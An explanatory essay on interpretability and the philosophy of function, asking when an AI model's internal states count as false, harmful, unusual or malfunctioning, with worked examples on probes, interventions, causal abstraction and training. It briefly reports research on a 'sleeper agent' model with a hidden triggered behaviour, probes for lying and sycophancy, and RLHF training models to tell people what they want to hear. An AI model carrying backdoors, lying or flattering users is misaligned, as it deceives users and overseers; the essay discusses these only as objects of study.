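# When an AI model's internal representations count as malfunctioning

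## What does it mean to say that a model's internal state has malfunctioned?

An internal state of an AI model is a pattern of numbers that the model computes on the way from its input to its output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these states and the computations behind them, and its results often lead people to call a state wrong, broken or faulty. Those words can refer to several different problems. A state may be false, harmful or merely very unusual. It may also be a malfunction, which means that some part of the model fails to do what that part is for. Malfunction is the hardest of these to establish because it presupposes that parts of a model are for something, and nobody wrote down a purpose for most of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people choose how a model learns but not what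 it learns.

### Looking inside a network

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises each list layer by layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that lets beginners look inside such models, calls the list at one layer and one token position an activation. The network computes new activations for each input, using weights, which are numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. An internal state therefore lasts only as long as the network takes to process an input, but the part of the network that produced it persists.

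A feature is a direction or component in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, such as the colour blue. Researchers use the word loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings: single neurons, directions, the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and the nodes of a circuit. Directions became popular because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If h is an activation and φ is a direction, both lists of numbers, then multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives φ·h, a rough measure of how strongly the feature is present. A feature "fires" when that number is high. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour in ways related to the thing it responds to.

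A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour that appears only when its input contains a trigger. The probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of over 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Later layers may never use it, and a powerful enough probe can succeed by fitting noise, so careful studies also train the same probe on random labels and compare the results.

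Interventions test whether a model uses the information in an activation, by changing the activation and observing the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in that context. Other interventions add a multiple of a feature's direction to an activation, or subtract the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If a subtraction makes the model worse at a task, the information mattered to the task. If nothing changes, the experimenter can conclude little, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

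### The horse feature and the cow

Suppose an image model has a feature that normally responds to horses, and the feature fires on a photograph of a cow in a dark field.

In the philosophy of mind, Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* describes a person who sees a cow that looks rather like a horse and believes it is a horse. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between two speakers, John and Steve, applies the example to neural networks. In its version, a model that cleans up noisy images receives a noisy image of a cow at night and fills it in as though it showed a horse.

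A probe might show that the activations still contain enough information to identify the animal as a cow. An intervention might show that damping the horse direction makes the model draw a cow. A researcher would then know what information the state carries and how it affects the output, but not whether anything inside the network had gone wrong. Perhaps the feature is for detecting horses and is defective, or perhaps it has no defect and the photograph was too dark. Or perhaps training only rewarded a response to large four-legged outlines, in which case the feature responded correctly to the dark cow.

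### Four faults that come apart

Ordinary broken things tend to be bad in several ways at once. A leaking heart valve is defective, uncommon, and harmful to the person who has it. In daily life we rarely need to separate these properties, but each can occur without the others.

An internal state can be false without having malfunctioned. A thermometer hung in the afternoon sun may read 31 °C on every sunny day when the air in the room is at 22 °C. The reading is false as a report on the room, but the thermometer is sound. Any other thermometer hung there would read the same, and nobody in the house relies on this one. Similarly, a language model whose training text ends before an election may name the previous office-holder to a user who already knows the result. The parts of the model that recall the name work just as they did before the vote, when the answer was true.

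Only things that represent something can be false in this way, so a heart can fail but cannot be mistaken. A model can have a false internal state without giving a false answer, because later layers may correct for it. If they don't, the false state may help explain the error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network in which one part misrepresents two different inputs as the same, and suggests that this could help explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

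An internal state can also contribute to harm without having any of the other faults. When someone has a severed artery, a healthy heart keeps pumping, and each beat drives more blood out of the body. The heart is performing its function in the typical way, but it hastens the person's death. Similarly, a translation model might accurately translate a swindler's letter into the victim's language, and the victim might lose her savings as a result. We might wish the company had built the model to refuse, but the internal states that produced the translation were accurate, typical, and working properly.

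A state is statistically abnormal if it is rare, or far from what is typical, in a stated comparison group. An endurance athlete in excellent health may have a resting heart rate of 40 beats a minute, far below that of most adults. Similarly, a language model may have a feature for a script that almost nobody writes any more. The feature fires once in many millions of tokens, and only when the script is present. An engineer screening the model for unusual states would flag this feature but find nothing wrong with it.

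Something can malfunction without being wrong, harmful or unusual. Suppose a factory makes a batch of thermometers with a bad seal, and almost all of them stick at 20 °C within a year. One of the stuck thermometers hangs in a room that happens to be at 20 °C. Its reading is true, it is doing no harm, and it is typical of its batch. It is still broken, because it would read 20 °C at any temperature. It may well mislead someone later, but it is broken already. Similarly, suppose part of a model used to recall capital cities but, after a faulty change to its weights, gives Paris for every country. A user who asks for the capital of France still gets the right answer, and the defect is not rare among copies of the model, because they all have the same damaged weights.

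The horse feature's response to the cow looks false, if the feature does stand for horses. The response may also be harmful, depending on what someone does with the picture, or unusual, depending on how many dark photographs the model receives. None of this determines whether the response is a malfunction.

### What a part is for

Whether a part of a model has malfunctioned depends on its function, but not in the mathematical sense of the word. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. A whole network is a function in this sense. Barez and colleagues write it as f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. The strength of the horse feature is also a function, since it has some value for any image. That value is high for the dark photograph, but nothing in the arithmetic shows that it should have been low, so a function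 in this sense cannot malfunction.

Hearts have functions in a different sense, in which a part's function is what it is supposed to do rather than just anything it happens to do. The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but that noise is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) makes the same point with noses, which hold up spectacles well even though that is not their function.

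Malfunction is possible because what something does can differ from what it is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a man whose pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, is damaged and can no longer secrete the hormone melatonin. The gland is malfunctioning because secreting melatonin is still its function. A pebble doesn't secrete melatonin either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it has no such function. If the horse feature also has no function, people may find its response to the cow inconvenient and may wish for a different model, but they have no grounds for calling the response a malfunction.

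Some people would rather not appeal to function at all. A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objected that a horse response to a cow is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the error is a physical fact that can be identified without reference to purposes. This may be a decent account of falsehood, but it works less well for malfunction. A working detector in bad light and a defective detector in good light can produce the same bad prediction, and the stuck thermometer in the 20 °C room produces a good one.

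Most philosophers who use the notion of function in theories of meaning regard it as purely descriptive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, the fact that a gland has the function of secreting melatonin implies nothing about what anybody ought to do. Likewise, saying that a model's feature is malfunctioning does not by itself give anyone a reason to fix it.

A part of a network could get its function from one of three sources that philosophers have proposed. The first is history. On an etiological account, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why the part exists or was worth keeping, as hearts exist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. The second is people's purposes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of the metal strip in a thermostat, which measures temperature because someone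 put it there to do so, and seems to lose that function when people use it for something else. The third is causal role, which is what the part contributes to some capacity of the whole system. This account leaves little room for malfunction, because it implies that a heart that can't circulate enough blood, due to a hole in its inner wall, doesn't have the function of doing so.

### What depends on the verdict

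Suppose now that someone does want the horse feature to stop firing at cows. The diagnosis decides where that person should work.

If the feature's job is to detect horses and a defect prevents it from doing so, the remedy is to repair the feature. Methods for this exist, at least for stored facts. Barez and colleagues describe causal tracing, in which researchers intervene on activations to find the components that most affect recall of a particular fact, and editing methods such as ROME, which use the result to choose which weights to change. They also warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it, because a transformer often stores the same information in several places and editing one of them may have little effect.

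If the feature is sound and the photograph was too dark, the failure comes from conditions unlike those in which the feature was learned. Editing the feature is the wrong remedy and could spoil a detector that works well by day. Better lighting would help, or a camera that works in the dark.

A third possibility is that training rewarded a response to any large four-legged outline. The feature would then be doing what training selected it to do, and more training of the same kind would preserve the response or restore it after an edit. To remove the response, the developers would have to retrain the model towards a different objective, for example by adding night-time pictures of cows and penalising the model when it mistakes one for a horse.

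Or perhaps nobody meant the model to tell cows from horses in the dark. If a farmer uses a model made for sorting holiday photographs to control a paddock gate at night, and the gate keeps opening for the cows, it makes sense to change how the farmer uses the model.

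## What shows that an internal state represents something and can be wrong about it?

The horse feature's response to the dark cow is false only if the feature stands for horses. If a feature stands for whatever makes it fire, it can never be wrong. The horse feature fires at horses in any light and at cows in the dark, so by this standard it stands for "horse or cow at night", and its response to the cow in the photograph was correct. Any other apparent mistake would just add another item after the "or". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

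In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve says that philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in purely physical terms began with correlation and ran into this problem. He gives the example of a neuron that fires at pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also at an impersonator. John says this causes trouble for interpretability, because a researcher who finds that a feature fires at horses and at some cows may conclude that it has several meanings, when it has only one and the network sometimes misclassifies cows as horses.

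A more accurate probe would not show whether a feature represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or represents "horse or cow at night" and is always right. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs, of which 480 show horses, 20 show cows in the dark and 500 show other things. The feature fires only at the horses and the dark cows, and at all of them. A probe that reads this feature agrees with the label "horse" on 98% of the photographs, and with the label "horse or cow at night" on 100%. A researcher who chose the label with the highest score would therefore find no errors. Keeping the label "horse" would mean counting the 20 responses to cows as mistakes, but the score does not show whether the feature misfired or the label is wrong. More photographs of the same kind would not settle this, because the feature would fire at the new dark cows too.

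*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", discusses a similar case in the brain. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain region that responds to faces responds to outlets in the same way. Its activity reliably indicates that either a face or an outlet is present, and if representing is only carrying information, the region represents "face or outlet". If we assume that the region's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. But the researcher supplies that assumption, and another researcher could reasonably assume a different task.

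### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. In one example, she imagines BERT, a language model from 2018, judging whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding asks what would make that explanation true.

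Her test for information uses a probe. Let Z be the property, in this case a word's part of speech, and let h be the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the part of speech before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, can't be lower than H(Z | h). So if a probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations must carry a good deal of information.

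To test whether the model uses the information, an experimenter removes it and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the later layers use the activation, so Harding uses probes as substitutes for them. She requires the intervention to make the predictions of the property less certain for every successful probe that is a plausible substitute, for instance because it is linear and no larger than necessary.

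The intervention should also leave everything else in the activation unchanged. This is hard because one activation carries information about many properties. In another of Harding's examples, a model must choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". If the experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, the model should assign about equal probability to the two verbs. But the same change might also damage information about how the words fit together, and then the experimenter could not tell which loss caused the result.

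Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish usable information from information that a system actually uses. They call information usable if it bears on the system's goals and is in a format the system could plausibly read. Researchers usually check the format with a linear probe. When a person judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, for example, many parts of her nervous system may carry usable information about direction, but only some of them contribute to her judgement. To find out which, researchers have to intervene, as neuroscientists did when they altered activity in one visual area of monkeys' brains and changed the animals' decisions.

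A researcher who knows only what information a system could use can explain how a kind of error could arise. If they also know what information it did use, they can trace a particular error to the state that caused it. For example, if a robot's hand closes on empty air, they would look for the state that affected the hand as though an object were there.

Baker and colleagues also describe errors in which a system has the right information but misuses it. A person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though her visual system still contains enough information to locate it. The network that mistakes a noisy image of a cow for a horse may be similar. If a probe can identify the cow from the activations, the fault may lie in how later layers use them.

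Harding's condition on error is that the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. An activation is incorrect if it leads the later layers, working as usual, to process the input as if it had a property it lacks, which usually makes the output worse. She proposes two more interventions to test for misrepresentation, "modify" and "correct", which change how the later layers interpret the activation. In the "waltzes" example, an experimenter could alter the activation so that the later layers treat the word as a noun, and see whether the model now accepts the sentence.

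This lets the horse feature be wrong, but only relative to a task. Harding stipulates the task, which she defines as a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. If the task is to restore photographs faithfully, drawing a horse is a bad result and the state behind it is incorrect, but the same state is fine if the task is to draw any plausible large animal. Training is an obvious place to look for the real task, although Harding notes that models go through several stages of training with different objectives.

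### States that stand for truth

Many researchers hope to find an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, so that they can check whether a model's answers match it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about sentences the model should get right, such as "Paris is the capital of France". This is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. A belief-like state can therefore be wrong about some sentences only if it is right about most of these easy ones. If a candidate state sorted easy sentences no better than chance, we would have picked the wrong state and would have no grounds for saying that the model was full of false beliefs.

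A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it has found a representation of truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any manageable set of sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the training data included other negated sentences.

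A coherent state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and marks a sentence and its negation in opposite ways. Coherence also requires that a method that works for two sentences still works when "and" joins them. A state would fail if it marked "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as doubtful. Coherence can be tested without knowing the facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties other than truth also meet this standard. For example, what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as what is true.

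Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the state work across all subjects, such as cities and numbers. A direction would fail if it marked truth only in sentences about numbers, or if it marked truth for one subject and falsehood for another. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is for the researcher's benefit. A model with a separate state for each subject could still track the truth, but researchers would have no single representation of truth to read.

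To test for use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. If its advice stays the same, the state fails the test. The test is difficult in general because true beliefs are as helpful for deceiving people as for informing them, so we can't predict what a model will do with a belief unless we know what else drives its output.

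They don't separately require that a state can be wrong. A state that assigns truth values can assign the wrong one, so they think it already meets that requirement.

### Do probes for truth carry over?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test uniformity by training a probe on one kind of sentence and applying it to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a linear probe on each of several question sets and tested it on the others. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on other general-knowledge sets, but probes trained on specialised subjects did not work on other sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" (90 degrees) is a loose description of some of these pairs.

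Two probes can also point in different directions when a third direction would work for both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Probes scored over 95% on the kind of data they were trained on, and carried over well among five types of truth. But a probe for what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored an AUROC of about 28% on those five types, well below chance. Probes for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, also failed to carry over. Training on all the domains together gave high performance on every one, so some directions work across all of them, and training on a narrow set can miss these directions. This does not show that such a direction would work on a domain left out of its training.

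A probe that scores far below chance separates true statements from false ones but swaps the labels. In an extreme case from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts in layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0% on negated versions of the same facts, labelling true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes for the same facts worked well on the negated versions. The language model's size and training may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and sets up a comparison of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

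The result for the early layers is an example of the disjunction problem in a real network. Perhaps the early state represents truth and is wrong about almost every negated sentence. Or perhaps it represents something like "these names belong together", which applies equally to "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". In that case the state is correct and the researcher has mislabelled it. Both descriptions fit the probe's scores. An intervention might help to choose between them by showing whether later layers use the early state as the truth value of the whole sentence or combine it with the "not".

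*Rift* (2026) reports the cleanest success, though its test was the smallest. It used honest and lying answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on only 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject picked out the lies in the others with a perfect score. The paper leaves transfer to other formats for future work. A probe for lies may also respond to the act of lying rather than to the falsity of the sentence.

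### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to find out what a state stands for. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be running and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, but no if one of the faces is frowning.

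A simple algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

The researcher first matches these variables to internal states. In a small network built by hand, the pictures enter as numbers x₁ to x₄. The first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replaces any negative result with zero, and does the same for x₃ and x₄. The two numbers for the first pair are equal exactly when its pictures match, so the researcher assigns them to B₁ and the other two to B₂.

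Second, the researcher swaps states between inputs. She runs the network on the diamonds with the smile and the frown, and it outputs "no". She then runs it on an input with two smiling faces, records the numbers assigned to B₂, and copies them into the first run.

Finally she compares the outputs. In the algorithm the swap changes B₂ from 0 to 1, which makes it equal to B₁, so the answer should change to yes. If the network's answer changes too, the two agree on this swap. The network implements the algorithm if they agree on all of them:

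τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state has to give the same values as running the algorithm under the translated intervention.

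Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues found no set of neurons that corresponded to B₁ or B₂ in a network that had learned this puzzle, but they did find a match after rotating the activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes. There have to be limits on which mappings are allowed. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that a powerful enough nonlinear mapping could, under certain assumptions, align any algorithm with a network. A match would then be no evidence of what the network's states represent.

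### Interventions that create unnatural states

Ablations and swaps change a network's activations, and we can learn about its ordinary workings from the result only if the changed activations resemble ones that it produces itself. Grant and colleagues show that they often don't. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost activation with the second coordinate of the top one gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural activation in the class. Enough swaps will produce points outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

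They then tested three common methods on real models. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. Another replaces the activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of features. The third, Boundless DAS, learns a rotation and swaps states along the new axes. All three methods produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other.

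Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Others are misleading. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that distinguishes class A from class B with three hidden units, the third of which stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activation for a B input changes the network's answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of B input, the answer changes only because the third unit switches on. An experimenter who saw this output would probably conclude that she had found how the network recognises A, when she had activated a pathway that it never uses on natural inputs.

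An altered state can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Ruling this out completely would require testing every context, which is not feasible. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the model's states from those it normally produces, and repeat the interventions in several contexts.

As a remedy, they also propose averaging, for each swap, natural activations that already have the values the swap is meant to produce, and adding a penalty for landing far from that average. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. In a simpler artificial setting, training on a version of the penalty alone, instead of on the network's outputs, cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of swaps still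 gave the predicted output. Rotations that kept altered activations closer to natural ones in training also tended to work better on new classes. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them, and the authors have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### A near match

Suppose that the interventions are sound and that a network follows the puzzle algorithm except on one pair of faces. The two faces differ, but they put the later layers into the state that matching faces normally produce, and the network gives the wrong answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts this as misrepresentation because the algorithm specifies what the state normally stands for, and the network departs from the algorithm on this pair.

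The paper also raises the objection that we could write a second algorithm in which B₂ is 1 for matching pairs and also for this particular pair. The network matches this second algorithm perfectly, so under that description the network makes no mistake. This is the same problem as "horse or cow at night", with an algorithm in place of a label. We can call the response an error only if we prefer the first algorithm, which fits the network less well.

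One reason to prefer the simple algorithm is that it may better predict what the network will do with new faces, since a list of known exceptions covers only the cases on it. This argument seems right when there are few exceptions, but it gets weaker as they accumulate. There is no obvious number of exceptions that separates a network that is often wrong about matching faces from one that is reliably right about something else.

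The paper's other reason is based on correction. If the larger system around the network treats the wrong answer as an error and adjusts the network towards the simple algorithm, that algorithm is a standard with some basis outside the researcher's preferences. But most deployed models have fixed weights, so for them the correction would have to have happened during training.

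## Can training give a part of a network a function?

Any process that could have set a standard for a network's parts must have happened before its weights stopped changing. Training is the obvious candidate, because it produced the horse feature and could have produced something else. Etiological accounts derive a part's function from its history. On such an account, the horse feature would have the function of detecting horses if it is there because it gave later layers information about horses during training.

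### Why hearts are for pumping

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright argued that saying hearts are for pumping blood roughly means that they are there because they pump it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied this idea to natural selection. Under Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Making a thumping sound is not a function of the heart, because it did nothing to spread the genes for hearts. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, so the definition allows for malfunction.

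Neander's definition depends on genes, which networks don't have, but she wrote it for physiology, and other versions let learning confer functions. Fred Dretske suggested that conditioning can confer them. Suppose a rat finds food whenever it presses a lever after a tone, and a brain state that responds to the tone comes to control the pressing. The state gained that control because it indicated the tone, so indicating the tone becomes its function. Justin Garson uses a looser notion of selection, arguing that differential retention is enough, meaning that some items last and others disappear because of what they do, even if none of them makes copies. Connections between neurons could then gain functions when a developing brain keeps them and loses others.

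Nicholas Shea's account concerns whole behaviours. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises it in a discussion of how language models learn. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of the same kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. Shea allows three ways for this to happen: natural selection, contribution to an individual organism's survival, and learning from feedback. Only learning from feedback closely resembles how a network is trained.

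### What gradient descent does to a feature

Nearly all modern networks learn by some version of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights. The basic rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

Here θₜ is the list of the network's weights after t updates. The loss, L(θₜ), is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some training examples. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry for each weight, equal to how steeply the loss rises if that weight goes up slightly and the others stay the same. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss.

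A very simple network shows how this can preserve a feature. Suppose that half of the training pictures show horses and half show other animals. Let y be 1 for a horse and −1 for any other animal, and let f be 1 when the horse feature fires and 0 when it doesn't. The later layers guess y by multiplying f by a single weight, v, and the loss is the average of (y − vf)². The feature fires on half of the pictures, and nine in ten of those show horses. The average of fy is then 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, the average of f² is 0.5, and the gradient for v is

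∂L/∂v = −2(0.4 − 0.5v) = v − 0.8.

If v starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the first update raises v to 0.08, the second raises it to 0.152, and further updates bring it close to 0.8. The loss falls from 1 to 0.68. At 0.8 the gradient is zero, and if anything disturbs v, later updates bring it back.

Now suppose the feature starts to fire as often on other animals as on horses. The average of fy drops to 0 and the gradient becomes v, so each update shrinks v by a tenth until the feature has almost no effect on the later layers. Therefore, in the original case, v stays at 0.8 because the feature carries information about horses.

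Training shapes the feature itself in a similar way. If u is a weight that affects how strongly the feature fires, then ∂L/∂u is the average of −2(y − vf) · v · ∂f/∂u. This gradient is 0 when v is 0, so in this network, training adjusts the feature only if the later layers use it.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, leave different numbers of offspring, and pass on their traits. A training run usually has one network, and each update overwrites the old weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, nevertheless describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights comes from its role in reducing the loss. They accept that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but consider this difference irrelevant because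 both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

This reply seems right about randomness, since hearts would still be for pumping even if mutations had tended to be helpful. But it doesn't deal with copying. For that we need something like Garson's differential retention, and evidence that training keeps some parts and discards others because of what they do.

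Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. It then developed a general method, and after 10,000 passes through the data it did well on new examples too. Once it had the general method, it lost the components it had used for memorising. So for a time the network contained two mechanisms for the same task, and training kept only one. Both gave correct answers on the training examples, so accuracy alone cannot explain which one survived. Some other pressure must have contributed, such as the penalty on large weights that many training runs include.

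Gradient descent also differs from natural selection in how a new part starts. In the simple network, the first update raised v from 0 because a larger v would lower the loss, even though the feature had never affected an output. A helpful mutation also arises before it has helped any organism, but its later benefit doesn't explain why it arose. In this respect gradient descent is more like an engineer who adds a part because it would be useful. After the first update, the feature does affect the output, and v stays near 0.8 because moving it would raise the loss.

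Training may be able to give part of a network a function whether or not it counts as "selection". *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) doubts that training clearly counts, but points out that on some leading theories, including Shea's, learning is enough to give something a function.

A reader of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* asked whether training puts any pressure on a particular component, since the loss belongs to the network as a whole. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, yet hearts have a function, and gradient descent at least computes a separate slope for every weight. The reader also argued that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement.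 Training might then have selected for the arrangement rather than for any single component, and a direction that a researcher labels "horse" might have no function of its own.

Most activations in a deployed model have never occurred before, so training can't have kept them, only the weights that produce them. Millikan suggested that a new item can still derive a function from the mechanism that makes it. If some weights have the function of producing states that carry information about the animal in a picture, then the state they produce for a new photograph has the function of carrying information about the animal in that photograph. This also helps explain how a function can involve things that played no part in the history behind it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of iPads, which people care about although iPads had no role in human evolution. A product launched after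 a model's training ended raises the same problem.

### Words or the world

Even if training gives parts of a language model functions, those functions may all concern text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the next token in existing text.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* lists Butlin among those who take the etiological approach. Butlin thinks that a model trained only to predict text has purely linguistic functions, so its parts can represent the word "rash" but not rashes. A chatbot built to diagnose patients is a better candidate for representing rashes, because its task concerns patients' bodies and tracking their symptoms would help it do that task. Patients can also ask a text predictor medical questions, but on this view that use gives the predictor's parts no new function, because it didn't influence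 how they developed.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this kind of scepticism that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. To predict the words of a physics textbook, for example, it helps to have some grasp of physics. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So training for prediction produced states that track something other than text, and the model uses them.

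Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the position exactly. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains fiction, lies and popular mistakes. If most writers repeat a myth, a model that predicted the truth would have a higher loss than one that predicted the myth. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that a model needs functions directed at particular things in the world, and that its representations of those things must help it fulfil those functions. It also argues that such functions are hard to find in pretraining.

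Coelho Mollo and Millière take an intermediate position. They call next-token prediction a model's proximate function, and the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens its ultimate functions. They think a model can acquire ultimate functions about the world through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this later stage of training, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The ranking instructions often include truthfulness, so they conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, and that a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. A model can have this function without being accurate. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a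 false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

RLHF rewards answers that people are likely to rank highly, and people sometimes prefer a false answer because they believe it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage as training models to tell people what they want to hear. The case for a truth-telling function is therefore strongest for questions where the raters had checked the facts. For other questions, the same training could equally support a function of pleasing the raters.

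Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a model can acquire a temporary function from its prompt. If a user gives several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for cyan, there is a right answer that depends on the colour. They count this as learning, although the weights don't change, because other researchers have found that learning from a prompt works like a form of gradient descent. Their suggestion fits Shea's account less well, because the examples come from the user and no earlier success of the model's own has strengthened its disposition to answer that way.

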